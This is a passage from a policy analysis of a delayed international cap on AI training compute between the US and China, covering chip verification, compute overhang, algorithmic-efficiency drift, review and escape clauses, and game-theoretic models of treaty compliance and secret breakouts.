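During the Cold War, verification was often the harder part of arms control. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory because it thought the US would use them for spying. By July 1963 the two countries had spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and they disagreed mainly about how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. They then agreed on a partial ban that each could check from outside the other's territory. Satellites later let them check limits on missiles without inspections too. Fearon concludes that the two sides bargained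 seriously about arms only once they could monitor the result.

Chips are much easier to hide from a satellite than missile silos, so a compute cap would probably need people or equipment on site to verify it. A long delay doesn't help if both governments spend it arguing about access. They could set earlier deadlines for the preparations, such as a complete count of chips within a year and inspectors in every large data center within two. If one country refused to let anyone count its chips in 2028, the other would learn years before the cap began that there was little point in relying on the agreement.

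Delay can also make the inspectors' job harder, because the number of chips keeps growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 percent missing. If the world's AI compute grew 64-fold and inspectors still missed 1.5 percent, the missing chips would have almost as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had at the start. Inspectors should be able to trace a larger share of new chips if they track them from the factory, which is a reason to start tracking early even if the cap comes much later.

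### Computing power that waits for the cap to end

If compute doubled every six months, as Gan's example assumed, it would grow 64-fold (2⁶) in three years. If it grew fivefold a year, it would grow 125-fold (5³) in that time. Fivefold a year is towards the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the largest training runs grew in the early 2020s. The total stock of chips presumably grew more slowly, because companies also used a larger share of their chips for each run.

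| Length of delay | Doubling every six months | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 5 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 125 times |
| 6 years | 4,096 times | 15,625 times |

Growth may well slow before six years are up, since factories and power stations take time to build. But if it continued for only three years, conditions would be very different from when the parties signed. Suppose that when they sign, a country would need all its chips for 100 days to do the largest training run the cap allows. Three years later, with 64 times as much compute, it could do the same run in about 38 hours, or about 19 hours if compute had grown fivefold a year.

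A cap on the size of each training run doesn't remove any of this capacity. The owners can use it to serve customers, then return it to training as soon as the cap ends or somebody breaks it. People who write about AI call this unused potential an overhang. The AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance very fast if an international agreement fell apart. It adds that during a pause companies might accumulate training data as well as chips, by generating data and storing it to use afterwards.

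The danger of an overhang is also an argument against slowing down at all. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that developing advanced AI sooner would probably make its final stages slower, because the overhang would be smaller. This conclusion suited his company's interests, and the world has bought many chips since then. But people who want a slowdown also worry about an overhang.

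A reasonable reply to Altman is that if a cap collapses after five years, the world has at most the chips it would have had anyway, and without the cap developers would have been using them to train larger models all along. Judged by compute alone, breaking the cap returns the race to roughly where it would have been, but later. The disagreement is about whether it is worse to get there in a sudden jump. If safety researchers and governments need time with each generation of AI to find out what can go wrong, skipping several generations could be more dangerous than going through them at full speed, but if they can learn most of what they need during the cap, the delay is still worth having. Developers might also struggle to make the jump quickly, since a training run a hundred times larger than any before it would raise unsolved engineering problems.

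The size of the overhang depends partly on whether investors expect the cap to last. If they do, they will buy chips only to serve customers, much as oil companies appear to have invested less when they expected climate policy to reduce demand. If they expect it to collapse, they have a reason to buy extra chips in case the race restarts. So a cap that few people trust could leave a larger overhang than one everybody trusts, and it would also be more likely to fail.

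Plan A proposes letting compute keep growing anyway. Developers could then use safer methods that need more compute, perhaps ten times as much, to reach the same capability. To deal with the overhang, the US would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data centers rather than let the other seize them. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It would limit the overhang if it worked, but each government would first have to agree to put its most valuable computers in a country bordering its main rival.

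### Limits for the years in between

A simpler way to reduce the rush before a cap is to impose a looser limit as soon as the parties sign. The AI Futures Project sees its proposed domestic pause as a similar stopgap until the government has better rules ready. Two rival countries could instead set a generous ceiling on training runs.

Setting the ceiling is difficult because restricting the leader early defeats the purpose of the delay. In the two-country example, the leader would sign only if the cap started at least four years later. If its training runs were growing fivefold a year, an interim ceiling would have to be 625 times its largest run to leave it unrestricted for that long, which is too high to act as a freeze. A ceiling of ten times its largest run would start to restrict it after about 17 months. The leader might accept that if it lost less from a loose ceiling than from the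 full cap, but uncertainty about who will be ahead would do little to persuade it, since it can be fairly sure of still leading in 17 months.

A freeze on the number of chips would deal with the overhang more directly. It would also preserve the American advantage in compute, which Transformer put at about ten to one, so China would have little reason to agree. Letting both countries' compute grow at the same rate has the same drawback, and it may not slow them much. Plan A's limit would still let chip production grow fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years.

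Registering chips would be less demanding for both sides, because neither would have to train smaller models. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would check the list and add new chips as factories produced them. The register would give negotiators a baseline that countries couldn't inflate later, and would make a secret stock harder to build up before the cap took effect. But like any count of chips, it would reveal who was ahead, so negotiators who are relying on uncertainty about that would do better to sign the cap first and start counting immediately afterwards.

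## Setting a compute number years ahead

If algorithms keep improving, a compute cap that two countries sign in 2027 will allow more capable AI in 2033 than it did at signing. Negotiators can accept that or arrange to revise the cap later. But by then one country may know it is ahead and may want something in return for agreeing to a revision.

### How a fixed number drifts

Researchers describe this drift in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method needs half as many operations to produce an equally capable model, every operation counts double. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data among these methods, as well as better algorithms. If efficiency improves by the same factor *g* every year, then after *t* years:

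*effective compute = training compute × g^t*

Suppose two countries agree on a training cap of 10^26 FLOP that starts in three years, and training efficiency improves threefold a year. When the cap takes effect, a training run at the limit will produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many operations to train when they signed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the multiple will be 216.

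| Improvement each year | Loosening after three years | Loosening after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 times | 729 times |
| 6-fold | 216 times | about 47,000 times |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 20-fold | 8,000 times | 64 million times |

Nobody has shown that any of these rates would last six years, so the last column only illustrates how quickly the differences compound.

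We can use the same arithmetic to work out how long a cap keeps a given model out of reach. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today needs ten times the compute the cap allows. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, developers could train an equally capable model within the cap after about 25 months. At sixfold a year it would take them about 15 months, and at twentyfold about nine.

Older arms treaties mostly set limits in steadier units than compute. In the notes to its draft treaty, MIRI cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974, though weapon designers may have learned to get more out of each test.

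### How fast methods improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scored models with the method behind Epoch's index. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute helps by itself, since Meta had used the same recipe at different sizes within each family. They attributed any progress that compute couldn't explain to better methods.

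Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. When they look only at the models with the most efficient methods of their day, they get ninefold, with a range of three to 40. Much of this spread comes from the Llama families. The original Llama implies fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

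They also estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. Over a six-year delay, the best model allowed under a fixed cap would improve by about 1.7 times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Their low and high estimates give a range of 0.6 to 2.9 times that distance.

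MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it, which is closer to what a cap's drafters need to know. For models from 2023 to 2025, the post finds that the compute required fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. It forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a fall between two-fold and 200-fold.

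The underlying numbers vary widely, with the required compute falling twofold a year for one level of capability and about 30,000-fold for another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that a method this sensitive wasn't reliable, and that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. The commenter still thought threefold was too low an estimate for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year for one score.

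Distillation may explain some of this speed. Another commenter suggested that this would make the result less alarming for governance. If a low-compute model is possible only after somebody has trained a high-compute one, a cap that blocks the high-compute model blocks both. This is much less reassuring if the cap starts in 2033, because high-compute models remain legal until then and developers could use them as teachers afterwards.

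A cap might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Developers' compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so some of the progress may have come from using a few inventions at larger scale rather than from a steady stream of new ones. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI points out that this result rests on experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. The estimate also leaves out gains from better data.

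Published estimates of software progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Negotiators could reasonably plan for threefold to tenfold a year, provided that people are still doing most of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI systems take over the research, software could improve so fast that limits on hardware hardly matter. In that case, no compute limit chosen in 2027 would remain effective.

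### Capability that the count misses

Developers also improve a model after its main training run, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Most estimates of progress capture this post-training poorly. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites a rough figure of tenfold a year for such improvements, with a warning to take it very lightly.

A cap that counts only the main training run would miss later training of the same model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes counting this later training, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the agreement enters into force. A delayed cap would need a similar clause tied to its own effective date. Otherwise, a developer could finish a very large run just before the cap took effect and keep improving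 the model for years. The drafters would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data with another model.

A model can also do better by working longer on each question. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and none of that computation counts as training. MIRI's draft doesn't limit it, because controls on the use of models would be more invasive than controls on training. MIRI thinks its agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that a delay could weaken it, and a cap that takes effect years later builds in a long delay. If the stock of chips grows as fast as it might, a developer in 2033 could use far more computation on each answer than anyone does today.

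A training run spread over many sites uses the same amount of compute, but the total is harder for inspectors to see. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. By MIRI's calculation, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such groups working together would need about a week, if slow connections between them didn't slow the training. To prevent this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same task, even in different buildings. This rule helps only if inspectors can find the groups, and in April 2026 MIRI published a post on whether covert training of this kind could undermine an international agreement.

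Better methods also make hiding easier. MIRI assumes that methods improve threefold a year, a figure from a 2024 paper that Ho also led, and concludes that the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink by the same factor. Starting from 16 chips, it would fall below one chip within three years.

### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest rule is to set one number and keep it fixed. Inspectors know what to check, neither country can argue for a different figure once it knows how it compares with the other, and neither can raise the cap by doing more training beforehand. The drawback is that the cap loosens over time, as the table shows. A fixed number also favors whichever country has the better methods in 2033, since it will get more out of the same number of operations.

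Lowering the cap on a schedule is meant to offset gains in efficiency. Suppose negotiators expect efficiency to triple each year, so they write a cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP in 2027, before it takes effect, and is divided by three every year. By 2033 it would be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency had in fact improved sixfold a year, the cap would be 64 times looser than they intended. If it had only doubled each year, the cap would be 11 times stricter than intended and would restrict small companies and universities that nobody meant to include. The schedule can therefore be far too loose or far too strict, but its error is much smaller than that of a fixed cap, which would be off by a factor of 47,000 if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

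A capability test would measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. MIRI would prefer this, but says that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the test would come after training, which is the dangerous step. The test would also have to stay useful for six years, much longer than most benchmarks last. And a developer who wanted permission to continue would have a reason to make its model do badly. A test seems more useful as evidence for changing the compute limit than as the limit itself.

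The remaining option is to give a body the power to adjust the number in response to events, which neither a fixed number nor a schedule allows. But the US and China would have to trust it with a decision that could make one of them lose its lead, and if they kept a veto, they would still control the decision.

MIRI's draft treaty, for example, prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. MIRI set the upper limit slightly below the compute used to train the best models of 2025, to leave some room for better methods. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so measured against that model, methods that improved threefold a year would use up that room in one year.

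A technical body can propose changes to these thresholds. Its director-general can also change one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. At first the council would consist of the US and China, each with a veto. If the director-general cut the upper limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 after a breakthrough in training methods, the country that made the breakthrough could veto the cut, and the limit would return to 10^24 after 30 days.

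This procedure works well when a surprise frightens both countries, but much less well when one of them likes a slow drift, because that country can block any correction by withholding its consent. In practice, the draft's threshold is therefore close to a fixed number.

MIRI's draft deals with the drift differently, by stopping the research that causes it. It would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence and restrict larger permitted runs to methods on an approved list. The technical body would learn from the monitored runs between the two thresholds whether methods were improving anyway. A delayed cap can't use this remedy effectively and still delay all its restrictions. A research ban that also waited until 2033 would come after six years of progress, and one that began at signing would restrict today's leader immediately.

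### What a review reopens

A planned review lets the parties correct a number that no longer makes sense. It also lets them reopen a bargain they struck without knowing who would gain from it. How much of the bargain they can reopen depends largely on what happens if they disagree.

Suppose the cap lapses unless both countries renew it just before it starts. In the two-country example, the country that turns out to be ahead gets 80 without the cap and 57 with it, so it will let the cap lapse. Both can foresee this when they sign. Each therefore expects 44, the same as with no agreement, and loses the 3.5 it would have gained from the uncertainty about who would be ahead.

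If the cap stays the same unless both countries agree to change it, the country ahead can't use the review to escape it, but whichever country benefits from the drift can refuse to tighten it. Under a falling schedule, the cap tightens automatically, and a country that wants to stop this has to persuade the other. The schedule's numbers will be wrong, but if drafters want to keep both the original bargain and the original strictness, a schedule that can be changed only by joint consent looks like the best of these choices.

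Barbara Koremenos argued for renegotiation in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). In her model, countries expect an agreement to benefit them overall but don't know how it will divide the benefits. They can sign a long agreement and live with the result, or sign a short one, see how it works and then renegotiate to restore the balance. Renegotiating is a burden, so it is worthwhile only if they are unsure enough about the division and dislike the risk enough. It is less attractive when results vary a lot for random reasons, because the countries then need longer to learn who is really gaining.

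Suppose an agreement yields benefits worth 10 a year to two countries. One will get 8 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. A country that doesn't mind risk expects 5 with or without renegotiation, so it would give up nothing for the chance to renegotiate. A country that values a payoff by its square root values this gamble the same as a certain 4.5, so it would give up as much as 0.5 a year to be sure of an even split later.

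Koremenos applied the model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some countries without nuclear weapons didn't want to renounce them forever before they knew how the treaty would work, so the parties agreed to a term of 25 years. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

Her argument fits a compute cap less well. The countries in the model learn how their agreement works by living under it, and they can't learn much from a cap that hasn't started. At a review in 2031, the US and China would know who was ahead and how far methods had improved, but not what complying was like. The countries in the model also restore the original balance, whereas Forethought expects the new terms to favor whichever side has become more powerful. That would destroy much of what the two sides gained by agreeing early.

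Forethought adds that two countries that know their deal is about to expire may race for the strongest bargaining position, and that the deal might then collapse before the talks begin. With a compute cap, a review set for 2032 could start a rush of its own in 2030. But Forethought also suggests that reviews may help countries reach a deal in the first place. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and this may have made the treaty possible.

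An escape clause adds flexibility without renegotiating the terms. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled such clauses for trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two governments agree to keep tariffs low, but neither knows when its own industries will press for protection so hard that it has to give in. An escape clause lets a government in that position raise tariffs for a while, accept a penalty and come back, instead of breaking the agreement and ending cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that escape clauses make agreements last longer and make them easier to reach, since signing is less risky.

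The penalty for suspending obligations can be too small or too large. Suppose a government gains 2 from a suspension in an ordinary year and 12 in a crisis, and would lose 10 in cooperation if it broke the agreement for good. If the penalty is below 2, the government will suspend its obligations every year. If it is above 10, a government in a crisis will break the agreement rather than accept the penalty. If it is between 2 and 10, the government will comply in ordinary years, suspend its obligations in a crisis, and return to compliance afterwards.

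Escape clauses suit tariffs because a government that raises a tariff can lower it again. A country that suspended a compute cap for six months could train a model far above the limit, then keep the model and any lead it gave. A penalty large enough to offset that advantage might be more than any country would pay. Escape clauses for compute therefore probably have to be narrower. For instance, MIRI's draft lets the technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

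### Deciding when the limit should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement should loosen or end. It surveys eight international regimes, including nuclear, biological, naval and environmental ones. None specifies the conditions for ending the whole treaty because its purpose has been met. They mostly set out how a country can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy its wording and others may try to keep the limit in place forever. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition should also leave governments enough control that they don't feel driven to break the agreement, and it helps if similar conditions have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then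 national control, then verifiability, then precedent, and grades the options as follows:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
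| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgments, and some look generous. An absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, for example, even though Finke also says that the lack of much harm from today's AI is weak evidence about stronger AI, and that somebody could stage incidents to keep the limit in force. Progress in preparedness gets the best grade for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. It might mean that hired testers fail to get harmful answers from a model, or that researchers can fully explain its outputs. Finke doesn't endorse any of these measures as sufficient.

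The recommendation therefore combines several options. The limit applies for five years, during which a new organization works out the conditions for loosening it. These must address loss of human control over AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the limit by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and left cuts for later. Finke reverses that order because AI moves much faster, so restrictions apply from the start and only the terms for lifting them are settled later.

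A country could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement suddenly getting enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out. If one of two rivals withdrew under the clause, the other would have four months' warning, not much longer than the 100-day training run in the earlier examples.

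Finke's plan needs some changes to work with a delayed cap. The five years would have to run from the effective date, because if they ran from signing in 2027, the agreement would end in 2032, before the cap had restricted anyone. While the organization did its work over those five years, threefold annual progress would loosen a fixed cap 243-fold, and sixfold progress would loosen it 7,776-fold. The parties could end up debating whether to relax a limit that progress had already loosened. Extending the limit also takes agreement, which the country ahead in 2038 could refuse. Finke suggests letting a subset of members decide if full agreement looks unlikely, but with two rivals there is no useful subset.

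The two countries could instead ask the organization to propose its conditions soon after they sign, while neither knows which of them will want the limit lifted. But they would then choose with much less evidence about what makes advanced AI safe, and Finke's reason for waiting is to gather that evidence.

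## Whether the stronger party complies when the date arrives

Suppose the US and China sign a cap in 2027 and honor the rest of the agreement until January 2033. By then they know which of them is ahead. In the two-country example, the leading country can expect 80 if it leaves and 57 if it stays, so it will stay only if it loses more than 23 in some other way by leaving.

Both countries can foresee this in 2027. Each expects to gain 3.5 from signing if the winner complies. If each thinks there is only an even chance of that, the expected gain falls to 1.75, and if each is sure the winner will leave, it falls to zero.

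### A promise the stronger side can't make believable

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they have used the idea mainly to explain wars. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the basic case. A country that is growing stronger wants to promise its neighbor that it won't exploit its strength later, and the neighbor wants to accept, since both would rather avoid a war. But both know that the promise won't bind the rising country once it is dominant, so the neighbor may attack while it still can.

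Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how a bargain between two countries breaks down when power shifts between them. The country that is stronger now could use its strength to lock in a share of whatever they are dividing, so the weaker country has to promise it at least that much. But if the weaker country later becomes the stronger one, it can get better terms and may break its promise. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, it is certain to want to. The country that is stronger now foresees this and uses its strength before the shift.

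According to *War as a Commitment Problem*, large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars that start because striking first gives an advantage, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. A compute cap affects future bargaining power because a country that stops training larger models gives its rival time to catch up.

This is why the laggard may be unable to buy the leader's compliance in 2033, even though the laggard gains 30 from the cap and the leader loses only 23. Suppose the laggard offers 26 in equal instalments over five years, and catches up after two years under the cap. By then it has paid 10.4 and has little reason to continue, because its rival no longer has a lead to exploit. The leader ends up with about 67, instead of the 80 it could have had by leaving. It can foresee this in 2033, so it leaves. Paying everything in advance doesn't help, since the leader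 could take the payment and still leave.

If such payments did work, they wouldn't make the original agreement less attractive. A country with an even chance of paying or receiving 26 in 2033 still expects 47.5 when it signs.

### What leaving could cost

If the leader leaves openly, its rival will presumably start racing again. That doesn't make up any of the missing 23, because the 80 the leader expects from racing already assumes that its rival races too. The threat to resume the race is more useful against secret cheating, since a leader that cheated while its rival kept complying could expect more than 80.

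Sanctions would be an additional penalty for breaking the cap, and they would have to take away something worth two fifths of what the leader gets under it. Chips are an obvious choice because no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced ones (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *Part III* of a series on controls built into AI chips). But an embargo stops only new chips and leaves the existing ones running, so it may work too slowly if the leader needs only a year or two to pull far ahead. A threat of sanctions also works only if there is something left to withhold. The US already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it might have to sell China more chips before it could threaten to stop.

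A country that breaks an agreement may also find it harder to make others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this for a related promise, that the US wouldn't use vastly superior AI to threaten the survival of its adversaries. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the US seemed to benefit. Countries usually hold one another to account through their future dealings, but a country that expected to dominate the world might not care much about those. Forethought similarly thinks that sanctions and reputation can't sustain a deal if breaking it lets one side win outright.

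Patell and Guest also point out that a penalty that looks large today may look small to a country that advanced AI has made much richer. The president who has to comply in 2033 may not be the one who signed in 2027, and even the same leader may want different things after gaining more power. Having paid for years of inspections gives a country little reason to stay in the agreement, because it can't recover that money either way.

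These doubts are strongest when the leader is certain of winning. In the two-country example, a leader certain of winning loses 23 by complying, while one with an 80 percent chance of staying ahead loses 12.4 and one with a 65 percent chance loses about 4.5. Ordinary sanctions and some embarrassment might outweigh a loss of 4.5. The leader would also stay in the agreement without any penalty if it had come to think that racing was dangerous enough.

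### Gan's model of a secret breakout

A country can also stay in the agreement and cheat. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country prefers a mutual pause to a race, but would do best by advancing secretly while the other paused. Gan uses the model to examine how much monitoring would deter this cheating and whether both countries would pay for it.

In Gan's main example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance, but if only one advances, it gets full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

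| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own program and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. The chance of catching it depends on how intensively they monitor, which Gan measures as *m*, the average number of findings a month, and on the response window of *w* months:

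*chance of catching a breakout in time = 1 − e^(−mw)*

A country complies if the certain 2.5 is worth at least as much as this gamble, which requires:

*m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383*

That works out to a 32 percent chance of catching the breakout. With a 12-month response window, reaching that chance requires a detection rate of about 0.032 per month, so inspections could deter a secret program even if inspectors took 31 months on average to find one.

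Cost also limits monitoring, because neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0). Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times *m*, which limits *m* to about 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives a minimum response window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

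The inputs are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and Gan also chose the monitoring cost for the example. Even if the inputs were right, a country that ignored the incentives and broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent with a 12-month window would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to buy. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome in the model, so the model shows when a pause can hold, but not that the countries will choose one.

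The leader also does better in Gan's model than in the two-country example. Gan's pause freezes the gap between the countries, so the leader keeps its share of control and gains from a safer world. The cap in the two-country example narrows the gap at the leader's expense. A cap that lets the follower train up to the same limit as the leader is more like that example than like Gan's pause. It gives the leader a reason to leave openly, which better monitoring would not remove.

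### Why the response window shrinks

When Gan's pause starts, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Much of its normal progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered. As it closes the gap, it has less left to learn from the leader and has to do the rest of the research itself.

Compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. A secret program that starts a year into the pause must make the same progress as one that starts on the first day, but it can do research about twice as fast. This leaves the other country less time to respond, even though neither country has visibly advanced.

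| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed each month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 neither country will pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months.

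That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold until at least month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain a pause at all. The date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart its program after an alarm or compute doubles every three months instead of six.

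The countries can also make pausing more valuable. In one version, the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a full pause by about a third. If the 10 percent risk in the payoff table falls by the same proportion, the value of pausing rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so on these numbers it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or some other safeguard.

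An agreement may also start too early. The scenario behind Gan's model has higher risks than the payoff table, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if the parties race from the start. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can then last until month 10.4. If the scenario's risk is much lower, the threat works from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1 at the original monitoring cost.

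A delayed cap could start with a shorter window than Gan's pause does. If negotiators fix the limit at signing and compute then grows 64-fold, a country could finish the largest permitted training run in 38 hours, as in the earlier example, and go well past the limit in a few weeks. But the countries could use the delay to make monitoring cheaper, and Gan's results are very sensitive to monitoring costs.

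Gan's main result also depends on counting the follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that passes the leader on the first day still doesn't reach the most advanced level of AI first, because the leader restarts on schedule and overtakes it. The follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive if winning meant reaching that level first. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make agreement harder, and repeated renewals, which could make it easier.

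### Easy to sign, hard to police

Two countries with nearly equal prospects are the most likely to sign a delayed cap, but if they are still nearly equal when it starts, they will have the least time to respond to a breakout. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start a pause, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

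If the two countries are also equal in capability, whichever runs a secret program takes the lead immediately. If any lead is enough to win, monitoring can't deter a secret program, however extensive it is. If a country needs a 12-month lead to win, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation can't start.

Cooperation does last longer when both countries expect equal control after a race. If the leader could expect 60 percent instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat, and cooperation would end at month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. In Gan's examples, cooperation therefore lasts longest between countries with similar stakes but a clear gap in their abilities, which may be an unusual combination.

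In the two-country example, by contrast, each country does better with the cap than without it when the odds are even, so a country has reason to leave openly in 2033 only if it is clearly ahead. Delay helps the countries sign before they know whether one of them will have a clear lead, so the agreement has to prepare for both cases. It needs penalties or payments large enough to make staying worthwhile for a clear leader, and inspectors who can find a secret program within a few months if the countries are nearly equal.

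### Inspection that reveals too much

Faster detection usually requires more intrusive inspection. According to Gan's summary, Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to assure each side of the other's compliance can itself threaten security. An inspection that shows a rival how many weapons a country has may also show where they are and how to destroy them.

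Inspectors might learn where a country's largest data centers are, how its developers train their models, and what those models can do. A leading country could lose part of its lead this way before the cap restricted anything. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments may keep AI chips at secret military sites and refuse to let anyone count them. Even if a government has no secret program, its rival can't confirm that without going inside such sites.

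Gan's monitoring cost includes the resources spent on inspections but not the danger of losing secrets. If each country considered that danger as costly as the inspections, its total monitoring cost would double, which is enough in Gan's example to rule out a pause from the start.

Technology might improve the trade-off. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that could prove a specific claim, such as that nobody had used them for a run above the cap, without showing inspectors the rest of the work. The owner would know what it was proving and could refuse. Satellite images, electricity use and chip suppliers' records could also give some evidence about sites that inspectors can't enter. Barnett thinks governments are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today but might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. The US and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear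 sites under the START treaties despite distrusting each other.

### Limits built into chips

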